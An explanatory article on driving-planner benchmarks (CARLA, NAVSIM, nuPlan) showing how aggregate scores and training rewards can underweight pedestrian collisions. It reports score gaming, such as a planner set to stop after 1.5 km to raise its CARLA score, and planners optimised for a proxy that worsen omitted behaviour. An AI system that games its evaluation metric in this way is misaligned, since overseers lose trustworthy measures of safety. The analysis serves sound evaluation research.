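# How a total driving score can hide pedestrian collisions and other specific harms, and how weights, ranked rules, constraints and safety limits respond

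## What is a driving score and how is it computed?

A driving score is a single number for how well an automated driving system drove. To compute one, researchers let the system drive in a simulator, or have it plan a few seconds of driving from a recorded traffic scene. They then measure things like how far the car got, whether it hit anything, whether it stayed on the road and how smoothly it braked. Each measurement is a subscore. A formula combines the subscores into an aggregate score for that drive, and researchers report the average over many drives on a leaderboard or in a paper. Because the score combines all the measurements, it can rise while one part of it, such as collisions with pedestrians, stays the same or gets worse.

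A driving score rates the planner, the part of the system that chooses where the car goes next. In "end-to-end" systems, one neural network turns camera images directly into a planned path, so the planner is more or less the whole system. The car it steers is called the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the surrounding traffic.

Developers want one number partly because the aims of driving can conflict. A car that never leaves its parking space avoids collisions but makes no progress. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, says an evaluation has to balance safety, comfort and progress for this reason. Competitions also need one number to rank entries. NAVSIM's 2024 competition drew 463 entries from 143 teams, and five separate subscores wouldn't determine even a winner unless one entry came first on all five.

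The resulting number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for good driving on real roads, which is harder to measure. How closely it reflects good driving depends a good deal on how the test works.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation judges a plan against a recording of a human drive. The planner receives the sensor data up to some moment and must plan the next few seconds, but its plan does not change the recording. The traditional measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path the human took. It takes little compute but is not a very good measure. It penalizes a safe path for differing from the human's, and *NAVSIM* reports that "blind" models, which receive only the car's own past motion, reached state-of-the-art results on it.

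In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives in a simulation, and each action affects the situation it faces next, so small errors can build up as they would on a road. CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated towns, works this way. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which also works this way and is built from 1,282 hours of real driving in four cities. A nuPlan simulation starts from a recorded scene and departs from the recording when the planner does.

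NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. The planner receives one moment of a recording and outputs a four-second path. A simplified overhead-view simulation then moves the ego vehicle along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while all other road users repeat what they did in the recording. *FlowR2A* (2026) calls the result a closed-loop score. *S2Planner* (2026) objects, in effect, that the planner does not run again after the first moment and nobody in the scene reacts to it. NAVSIM therefore seems better described as open-loop evaluation that measures collisions and progress instead of displacement error.

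Even in closed-loop simulation, pedestrians may not react to the ego vehicle. Vehicles in nuPlan can follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, so they brake for the ego vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists only replay the log, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour "often uncooperative" and hard to model. A simulated pedestrian therefore never hesitates at the kerb or jumps back in response to the ego vehicle.

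Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, ran 83 planners through a newer version of NAVSIM and through nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. A cut-down form of their score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's, while displacement error had almost none. This is an improvement on displacement error, but both scores are proxies for real driving, and they share most of their components. They do not claim any direct correlation with how vehicles perform on real roads.

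### The CARLA driving score

CARLA's public leaderboard sends a planner along set routes with staged traffic scenarios. The driving score for route $i$ is

$$\text{driving score}_i = R_i \times P_i$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of the route that the planner completed and $P_i$ is an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define the penalty as a product, with one factor $p_j$ for each of the $n_j$ infractions of type $j$:

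$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, replace the factors with coefficients $c_j$ and put their sum in a denominator:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor (1.0 and 2.0) | Coefficient (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
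| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A severe infraction has a small factor but a large coefficient. If a route's only infraction is one pedestrian collision, both formulas halve its score. The two scores diverge as infractions accumulate. Running ten red lights gives $0.70^{10}$, or about 0.03, under the product, but $1/(1+4) = 0.20$ under the sum.

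If a car covers 90% of its route, bumps one other car, and runs one red light and one stop sign, version 2.1 computes its score as follows.

1. Add the coefficients: $0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.35$.
2. Compute the penalty: $1/(1 + 1.35) = 0.426$.
3. Multiply by the completed percentage: $90 \times 0.426 = 38.3$.

The older product gives the same drive $0.60 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.336$, and so a score of 30.2.

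Since version 2.0, the leaderboard has also penalised two faults not listed in the table: driving much more slowly than nearby traffic and running out of time in a scenario. Distance covered off the road adds nothing to the score. A route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or does nothing for 180 seconds, among other reasons. After a collision, the car takes a penalty but may drive on. The leaderboard ranks planners by their average driving score across all routes. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes another benchmark that uses the simulator, Bench2Drive, which has 220 CARLA routes and includes a driving score among its official metrics.

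### The Predictive Driver Model Score

NAVSIM's score, the Predictive Driver Model Score or PDMS, treats some subscores as gates and averages the others. A gate multiplies everything else, so failing it cuts the score of that scene or sets it to zero. The formula is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

with NC for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, EP for ego progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. The numbers 5, 5 and 2 are weights, and dividing by their sum keeps the result between 0 and 1. Papers usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

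The definition is limited to "at-fault" collisions because the other road users follow their recordings and can't brake, so a car behind may run into an ego vehicle that slowed down more than the human driver had. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, therefore count only collisions with something stationary, collisions in which the front of the ego vehicle hits anything, and collisions with its side while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane. That leaves out collisions from behind and collisions while the ego vehicle is standing still. By the same list, a collision in which a pedestrian's recorded path runs into the side of a moving car does not count either if the car is keeping to a single lane away from an intersection.

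The collision gate is 1 if there is no at-fault collision, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 after any other, whether the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian or a car. The drivable-area gate is 0 if any corner of the ego vehicle leaves the road surface. Progress is the distance covered along the route, as a share of the distance that a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, found it could safely cover in the same scene. For time to collision, the simulator repeatedly projects the ego vehicle forward at its current speed and heading, and the subscore is 1 only if a crash is always more than 0.9 seconds away. Comfort is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and a few similar quantities stay within thresholds taken from human driving.

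Here is one scene. The planned path hits nothing and stays on the road, so both gates are 1. It covers 16 metres where PDM-Closed would have managed 20, which makes progress 0.8. It keeps its distance from other road users but brakes too sharply, so time to collision is 1 and comfort is 0. The score is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.8) + 5(1) + 2(0)}{12} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75.$$

If one corner of the car had crossed the kerb, the scene would have scored 0. A car that stands still in front of an open road without obstructing anyone scores $(0 + 5 + 2)/12$, or 0.58.

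NAVSIM took the weights for its subscores from PDM-Closed and a 2023 nuPlan competition. *NAVSIM* calls them reasonable and robust because the top three entries in its own challenge kept their places when all the weights were equal. This is fairly weak support, since it suggests that those three entries were ahead however one weighted the subscores, but has little bearing on how much progress should make up for a near miss.

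A planner's published average score can depend heavily on which scenes were tested. A dummy planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed scored 78.7 on ordinary recordings but 22.4 after Dauner and colleagues filtered out the easy scenes and the badly labelled ones. *S2Planner* warns that putting average subscores into the formula doesn't necessarily give the average score. The dummy planner's averages on the filtered scenes (68.6 for collisions, 59.3 for drivable area, 21.1 for progress, 47.8 for time to collision, 100 for comfort) would give 18.5, not 22.4, presumably because its failures cluster in the same scenes.

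### The extended score

The second version of NAVSIM uses the Extended PDMS, or EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new gates are driving-direction compliance (DDC), which penalises driving the wrong way, and traffic-light compliance (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) joins the average, and two measures of smoothness, history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC), replace the single comfort term. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) defines the additions. Lane keeping fails when the car stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long, except at intersections, where the map's centrelines may be unreliable. Extended comfort compares the planner's successive plans and fails if they imply jerky changes from one to the next.

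A filter then adjusts the subscores. If the human driver in the recording committed the same violation in that scene, the filter sets the planner's subscore to 1. Cao and colleagues added it so that planners would not be penalised for labelling errors or for sensible breaches, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. They concede that it may hide real failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". As written in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the filter checks only whether the human violated that metric. If the human entered the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, a planner that strays into oncoming traffic for no good reason in that scene also gets a 1.

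Published scores depend on which version of the filter was used. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before a correction to the filter with an asterisk. In *VAULT*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) report that their own planner scored 88.3 under the original evaluator and 91.2 under the corrected one. They attribute the difference to the change in scoring, not to better driving.

The full protocol also has two stages. The planner first handles the real recording, then synthetic camera views rendered in advance from positions around where the human driver ended up. The second-stage score is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the views closest to where the planner's own plan would have taken it. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by this average. Many papers skip the second stage and use easier scenes, which Cao and colleagues discourage. The best score on their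 own two-stage leaderboard of hard scenes was 56.6 in March 2026, and the 91.2 above should not be read as a large improvement on it.

### nuPlan's closed-loop score

PDMS is a faster reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, which has four gates: at-fault collisions, drivable area, driving direction and "making progress". *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the threshold for "making progress" as 0.2 of the expert's progress, so a car that stands still where the expert drove on scores 0 in nuPlan, compared with 0.58 under PDMS. The weights in nuPlan's average, out of 16, are 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

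| Part of the score | PDMS | EPDMS | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | gate | gate | gate |
| Drivable area | gate | gate | gate |
| Driving direction | – | gate | gate |
| Traffic lights | – | gate | – |
| Making progress | – | – | gate |
| Progress | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to collision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed limit | – | – | 4 |
| Lane keeping | – | 2 | – |
| Comfort | 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 |

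### Scores as rewards and as selection criteria

Most end-to-end planners learn by imitation, which means training a neural network to reproduce recorded human driving. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) describe this as still the dominant method, but explain that recordings contain few examples of a car recovering from trouble, so a planner that drifts off the familiar path tends to drift further. Plain imitation learning doesn't require a driving score.

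Reinforcement learning does need something like one. The planner drives in a simulator by trial and error, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that a formula pays out at each step. Somebody has to write that formula. Rowe and colleagues use a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and so on to train the planner that teaches their final one. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, stay close to the CARLA driving score instead. Their reward at time $t$ is

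$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the share of the route covered in that step, the factors $p_t$ fall below 1 for lesser faults such as speeding, and $T$ is a final deduction of 1 for a collision or a red light. Any major infraction also ends the drive, and with it the chance of further reward. They designed the formula so that a drive with the highest possible reward also has the highest possible driving score. The resulting planner scored 64 on a set of 36 CARLA routes, 42 points above Roach, an earlier planner that also learned by reinforcement.

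A planner can also use a score to choose its path while the car is driving. The PDM score was first used this way. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths (five speeds, each with three sideways offsets), simulates them, and follows the one with the highest score. NAVSIM later adopted the scoring function as a benchmark. Newer planners also use the score in training. *FlowR2A* builds its reward from the same PDM score that later evaluates it. Xing and colleagues train their planner to imitate both human paths and paths it generated itself that the official evaluator rated as perfect. At test time, their planner generates 1,024 candidates per scene, and a second network, trained to predict the official score, chooses one to execute. The planner reaches a PDMS of 94.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. They write in their ethics statement that benchmark scores "do not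 establish safe behavior in real traffic".

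## How much does hitting a pedestrian cost in the score?

In a 20-route test on CARLA's leaderboard, hitting one pedestrian lowers a planner's score by at most 2.5 points out of 100. In NAVSIM's standard test, it lowers the score by less than a hundredth of a point. Both reductions follow from the score formulas and the number of drives in the average, and they determine how much progress, comfort or rule-keeping makes up for a collision.

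### Prices on the CARLA leaderboard

Suppose that three planners drive the same 20 routes under the version 2.1 rules.

| Planner | Scores on the 20 routes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Completes every route but hits one pedestrian | 19 at 100, one at 50 | 97.5 |
| Completes 97% of every route, with no infractions | 20 at 97 | 97.0 |
| Completes every route but runs a stop sign on three of them | 17 at 100, three at 80 | 97.0 |

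The planner that hit a person ranks first, ahead of the planner in the second row, whose worst fault may have been stopping 30 metres before the end of each one-kilometre route.

On a completed route with no other infraction, running a stop sign lowers the score by 20 points, running a red light by 28.6, hitting a static object by 37.5, hitting a vehicle by 41.2 and hitting a pedestrian by 50. If each happens on a separate route, running five stop signs loses as many points as hitting two pedestrians.

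A pedestrian costs less on a route that has already gone wrong. If the infractions so far have coefficients that add up to $S$, one more with coefficient $c$ takes off

$$R\left(\frac{1}{1+S}-\frac{1}{1+S+c}\right)$$

points, where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed. This shrinks as $S$ grows. A planner that has hit a vehicle on a completed route has 58.8 points left, and hitting a pedestrian as well takes it to 37.0, a cost of about 22 points. The older product took the same planner from 60 to 30. So the change of formula left the price of a first pedestrian at 50 points but made later ones cheaper.

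Under version 2.1, hitting a second pedestrian on an otherwise clean route lowers the route's score by 16.7 points, and hitting a third lowers it by another 8.3. No route can lose more than 100 points, so a planner that hits more people can rank higher. For example, a planner that hits ten people on one route and drives the other 19 perfectly averages 95.5, while one that hits one person on each of two routes and drives the other 18 perfectly averages 95.0.

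Multiplying by route completion also means that, within a single route, a planner can score higher by hitting a pedestrian than by stopping. If a crowded crossing is 30% of the way along, a planner that stops there for good scores 30. A planner that pushes through and finishes the route scores 50 if it hits one person and 33.3 if it hits two. If it hits one person, the two choices score the same only when the crossing is at the halfway point.

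CARLA also lists infractions per kilometre by type, which shows pedestrian collisions separately, but it ranks planners by the driving score. The coefficient for hitting a pedestrian is the same at walking pace and at 50 km/h. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) criticises many training rewards for a similar flaw, since a flat collision penalty treats a slow bump like hitting a pedestrian at speed.

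### Compensation across scenes in NAVSIM

NAVSIM's collision gate is much stricter within a scene, because progress and comfort can't raise the scene's score once the gate sets it to 0. But the published score is an average over scenes, so higher scores in other scenes can offset that 0.

The usual test set, navtest, has 12,146 scenes, according to *SV-WAM* (2026). One zeroed scene therefore costs at most

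$$\frac{100}{12{,}146} \approx 0.008$$

points. Papers usually print one decimal place, and it takes about 12 zeroed scenes to lose a tenth of a point.

In the PDMS, passing the comfort test is worth 2/12 of a scene's score, so braking gently enough to pass it in six more scenes offsets hitting a pedestrian in one that would otherwise have been perfect. Keeping a safe time to collision is worth 5/12, so doing so in three more scenes more than offsets the collision. A gain in progress of 0.02 percentage points per scene across the whole test set would also offset it.

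Once a scene's score is 0, further harm can't lower it, so a plan that hits two pedestrians scores the same as a plan that hits one. A plan that hits nobody but puts one corner of the car over the kerb also scores 0, the same penalty as hitting a person.

Published results contain trades of this kind. *SUV* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an EPDMS on navtest of 90.1 for SparseDriveV2 and 89.7 for DriveFine, although SparseDriveV2 has the worse collision subscore (98.1 against 98.7). Over 12,146 scenes, that difference amounts to about 73 more scenes with an at-fault collision, or more if some of them involved static objects, which are penalized half as much. SparseDriveV2's higher subscores for progress (91.1 against 88.7) and for staying on the road (98.1 against 97.3) more than offset the difference.

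The subscores do not show how many of those collisions involved pedestrians. Because the gate treats pedestrians and cars alike, a planner could start hitting pedestrians instead of cars and keep the same score.

Preventing every collision would not raise a good planner's score by much. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists DriveFine with a collision subscore of 98.8 and a total of 91.8 on the original PDMS. Removing all its at-fault collisions would add at most 1.2 points to the total, and raising its progress subscore from 86.9 to 90 would add about as much. A developer who cared only about the total and had time for only one of these improvements would have little reason to choose reducing collisions.

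Hitting pedestrians takes especially little off the total score because few scenes have a pedestrian in the car's way. If one scene in 200 did (an invented figure), a planner that hit every one of those pedestrians would lose at most half a point. NAVSIM filters out easy scenes, which probably raises the share with some kind of conflict. But Dauner and colleagues also treated scenes where the human driver scored below 80 as badly labelled, and removing those would also remove any scene in which the driver really did hit somebody.

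The at-fault filter can reduce the penalty for hitting a pedestrian to zero, because it ignores some collisions with the side of the car. A planner that passes people too closely could benefit from this.

The number of points lost for hitting a pedestrian also depends on how many scenes are in the test, which has nothing to do with harm. NAVSIM's set of hard scenes, navhard, has 450 real scenes in its first stage, so a zero on one scene lowers the first-stage average by up to 0.22 points, 27 times as much as on navtest. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) counts 103,288 scenes in the training set, navtrain, where hitting one pedestrian lowers the average by less than a thousandth of a point.

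### How to audit a reward function

The same kind of arithmetic works on the rewards used to train planners by reinforcement learning, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned it into a method in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They proposed eight "sanity checks", of which only the one on loopholes needs training runs.

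| Check | What it looks for | What they found in driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Extra rewards that hint at how to drive, to speed up learning, and may distort the goal | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, for example to keep cars in the centre of the lane |
| 2. Mismatched preferences | A better total for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | All 9 rewards |
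| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in a trained planner that the reward encourages | Nothing blatant, though one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Outcomes that it counts twice, such as damage under both collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the trained planner behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
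| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 means that the reward has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat checks 5 to 8 as warnings.

#### The preference test

Check 2 compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with leaving the car parked. Knox and colleagues presumed that anybody would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash. They could estimate the return of each option, which is the sum of all its rewards, for nine of the ten papers. In seven of those nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

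In most of the seven, the car earned points at every step for moving and lost a modest number once, at the end, if it crashed. The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. After a small deduction for leaving the lane, a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route scored 501 points, while one that stayed parked scored 0.

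The reward for CIRL, a planner from 2018, included a specific penalty of 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. But a car driving at 60 km/h gained 60 points every tenth of a second, so it gained 120 points in the last fifth of a second before impact, more than the penalty. Overlapping the oncoming lane for one second lost the car 1,000 points, ten times as many as hitting a pedestrian.

Under some rewards, a car could lose more points by waiting than by crashing. A 2019 reward for driving a roundabout subtracted 1 point for each second of waiting and 10 points for a collision. A car stuck behind something immovable until the 50-second limit would lose 50 points, while ramming it straight away would end the drive with a loss of 10. Abouelazm and colleagues point to the same conflict, and add that a collision penalty is hard to interpret by itself because its effect depends on the size of every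 other term in the reward.

#### The indifference-point test

Two of the nine rewards passed the preference test, which only asks about a certain crash. Check 3 asks how likely a crash can be before staying parked becomes the better choice. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the indifference point is the $p$ for which driving and staying parked have the same expected return $G$:

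$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

One of the two rewards that passed comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The reward subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed the crossing was 20 metres long and took four seconds.

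1. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.
2. A crash halfway returns $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$.
3. Waiting until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and returns $-1$.
4. The indifference point is $(-1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835$.

So the reward favours driving over waiting as long as the car gets across more than about five times for each crash. To compare rewards with one another and with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted $p$ into distance:

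$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length in km}$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. In this example, the result is 0.11 km, or one collision every 110 metres.

The human benchmark was the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to estimate the rate for the same teenagers when legally drunk. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for crowded streets, and its collision penalty grew with the square of the speed. It still allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the estimate for drunk teenagers.

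#### How far the results go

These estimates are rough, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They calculated the returns from typical speeds and distances rather than from recorded drives, and assumed a one-kilometre route where a paper did not give enough information. They also ignored discounting, which counts later rewards for less, because they regard it as an aid to learning and not part of the task. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so it should not be held to the standards of real roads. They call the human figures very rough bounds and invite readers to try other assumptions, but expect the overall result to hold. That seems likely to me, since the gap is 2,000 times even for the strictest reward.

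The tests also evaluate only the reward, not the driving of a car trained on it. A planner trained on a lenient reward may still drive carefully, because a crash usually ends the drive and the chance to earn more reward. But the tests do show that designers could not use such a reward to tell whether the planner was too dangerous to use.

A practical argument against heavier penalties is that they can keep a planner from learning to drive. Early in training a planner crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may correctly learn that its best option is not to move. It then never gets the experience it needs to improve. *DriveMind* (2025) reports something like this for two baseline planners whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, one of which settled at close to zero speed. However, those baselines earned nothing for progress, so they are weak evidence against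 combining a heavy penalty with a reward for arriving. A third baseline, with a reward for smooth driving and large safety penalties, did move but was often too cautious.

Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but think lenient rewards are the wrong solution. The effect of a penalty depends on how well the planner currently drives, but the harm of a collision does not. They suggest starting from a planner that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the planner improves. The final reward would then have the risk tolerance that people want on real roads. They did not test either suggestion.

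### Newer rewards and the scores themselves

All the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined date from before 2021, and no comparable audit of driving rewards from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The closest work develops the method but doesn't apply it to a new set of driving rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) replaces the pass-or-fail preference test with a coefficient that compares a person's ranking of possible outcomes with the reward's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the paper's example, a car gets 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a one-in-ten chance of crashing is then worth $0.9(10) - 0.1(50) = 4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. In a study with 11 practitioners, the coefficient helped people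 choose better rewards, but the task was small, artificial and unrelated to driving. The human study in the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), used a spacecraft-landing game.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars 1 point for reaching their goal and takes off 0.75 for a collision. The cars may carry on after a collision, and one that hits something once and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, which is better than the 0 for staying put. If a crash ended the trip, the reward would pass the preference test, because −0.75 is worse than 0. The indifference point would be $0.75/1.75 = 0.43$, so driving would still score better on average than staying put as long as fewer than 57% of trips ended in a crash.

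That reward trains simulated traffic, where some bad driving may do no harm. Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draws the weight on vehicle collisions at random between 0 and 1 for variety, so some simulated drivers receive almost no penalty for crashing. By contrast, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a collision penalty large enough that avoiding collisions is meant to outweigh everything else. These examples are too few to tell whether driving rewards have become stricter overall since 2021.

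Knox and colleagues say that their checks also apply to performance metrics, and the scores in use today give mixed results. CARLA's driving score fails the preference test. A car that hits a pedestrian halfway along its route and goes no further scores $50 \times 0.5 = 25$, while a car that never sets out scores 0. Because the score cannot fall below 0, staying parked never scores higher than driving, however often the car hits people. This matters less for a leaderboard than for a training reward, since nobody would submit a parked car to a leaderboard, but it means the score has no threshold at which a planner counts as too dangerous to drive.

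The PDMS passes, because a scene with an at-fault pedestrian collision scores 0 and a car standing still on an open road scores 0.58. Its indifference point is still low. If every scene without a collision scored a perfect 1, driving would have a higher average score than standing still as long as the car hit a pedestrian in fewer than five of every twelve scenes.

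## What happens when a planner is optimised for the score?

Optimising a planner for a driving score usually raises the score and often improves some of the driving that the score measures. It can also worsen behaviour that the score leaves out or barely counts. On CARLA's long routes, one planner scored five times as high by stopping permanently after 1.5 kilometres. On NAVSIM, a planner trained to raise its PDMS scored higher but also drove against the direction of traffic more often.

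### Goodhart's law and omitted attributes

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In driving, the law predicts proxy failure, where the score improves but the driving it is meant to measure does not. The law doesn't specify when this happens or how bad it gets. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more precise result about one cause, a proxy that leaves out some of the things people care about.

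Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$. People's true utility, $U(s)$, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum, $b_i$. The proxy counts only $J < L$ of the attributes, and an optimiser keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

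Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed resources for an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy further, so the process could not have settled yet.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which true utility falls below any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. For every level $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ must also form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than $u$. This tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that trading one attribute for another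 eventually stops being worthwhile.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. In an invented driving example with the same limit, the attributes are progress, comfort, distance from other cars and distance from pedestrians. Each has a minimum of 0, and true utility is their sum. If all four start at 5, they reach the limit and utility is 20. Optimising a score that counts only the first three raises each of them to $\sqrt{100/3}$, or 5.77, and reduces distance from pedestrians to 0. This raises the score from 15 to 17.3 but lowers utility from 20 to 17.3.

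The theorem only partly fits real driving scores. It concerns attributes that a proxy leaves out entirely, and both CARLA and NAVSIM count pedestrian collisions. NAVSIM does leave out the difference between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car, and between hitting one person and hitting two. The model also assumes that the optimiser never stops early, whereas real training ends well before the score reaches its maximum, and a planner that still drives badly may improve on every attribute at once. Finally, the model's proxy always rewards more of whatever it counts, while PDMS stops rewarding comfort once the car passes the comfort test. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying where damage might occur than for predicting how much there will be.

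Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two ways to prevent the loss. The first is to have the optimiser hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy matches true utility on the remaining attributes, it can then rise only when utility does. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep revising the proxy. People choose the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, let the optimiser run briefly, then choose again. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes no resources and works slowly compared with how often people step in. CARLA's organisers eventually did something similar, although less systematically.

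### Stopping early on the CARLA leaderboard

Suppose that infractions come at a steady rate, so that every kilometre multiplies the penalty in CARLA's older, multiplicative score by the same factor $I$. On a route of $k$ kilometres, a planner that drives a share $x$ of it then scores about

$$S(x) = x \, I^{kx}$$

on a scale of 0 to 1. Driving further raises $x$ steadily but shrinks $I^{kx}$ exponentially. Setting the derivative, $I^{kx}(1 + kx \ln I)$, to zero puts the highest score at

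$$x = -\frac{1}{k \ln I}.$$

If this is less than 1, the planner does better by stopping before the end.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues noticed this while preparing TransFuser++, an end-to-end planner that learns by imitation, for the 2024 CARLA competition (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024). They estimated a route length of 10.295 km and a factor of 0.43 per kilometre.

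1. The logarithm of 0.43 is −0.844.
2. Multiplying by the route length gives −8.69.
3. The best share to drive is $1/8.69 = 0.115$, or about 1.18 km.

The formula predicts a score of 4.2 out of 100 for stopping there and 0.02 for driving the whole route. Because both inputs were estimates, Zimmerlin and colleagues set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km instead. They ran each version three times on 20 long validation routes, both after training on all towns and after training without the test town.

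| Training data | Stops after 1.5 km? | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Without the test town | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Without the test town | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Both rows of each pair use the same neural network. In the first pair, the infraction penalty improved tenfold only because the car drove a sixth of the distance.

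The simple formula matches these results fairly well. For a stop at 1.5 km, it predicts a score of 4.1, and the measured score was 5.10. For the version that kept going, it predicts about 0.2 at the share of the route completed, and the measured score was 0.96. Infractions probably don't occur at the same rate everywhere, and a few nearly clean routes can raise an average that is otherwise close to zero.

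On the official leaderboard, the entry with the highest score, 6.9, completed only 18.1% of its routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues, whose own entry came second, infer that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". Implicit stopping could include getting stuck, which the completion figures can't distinguish from stopping by design.

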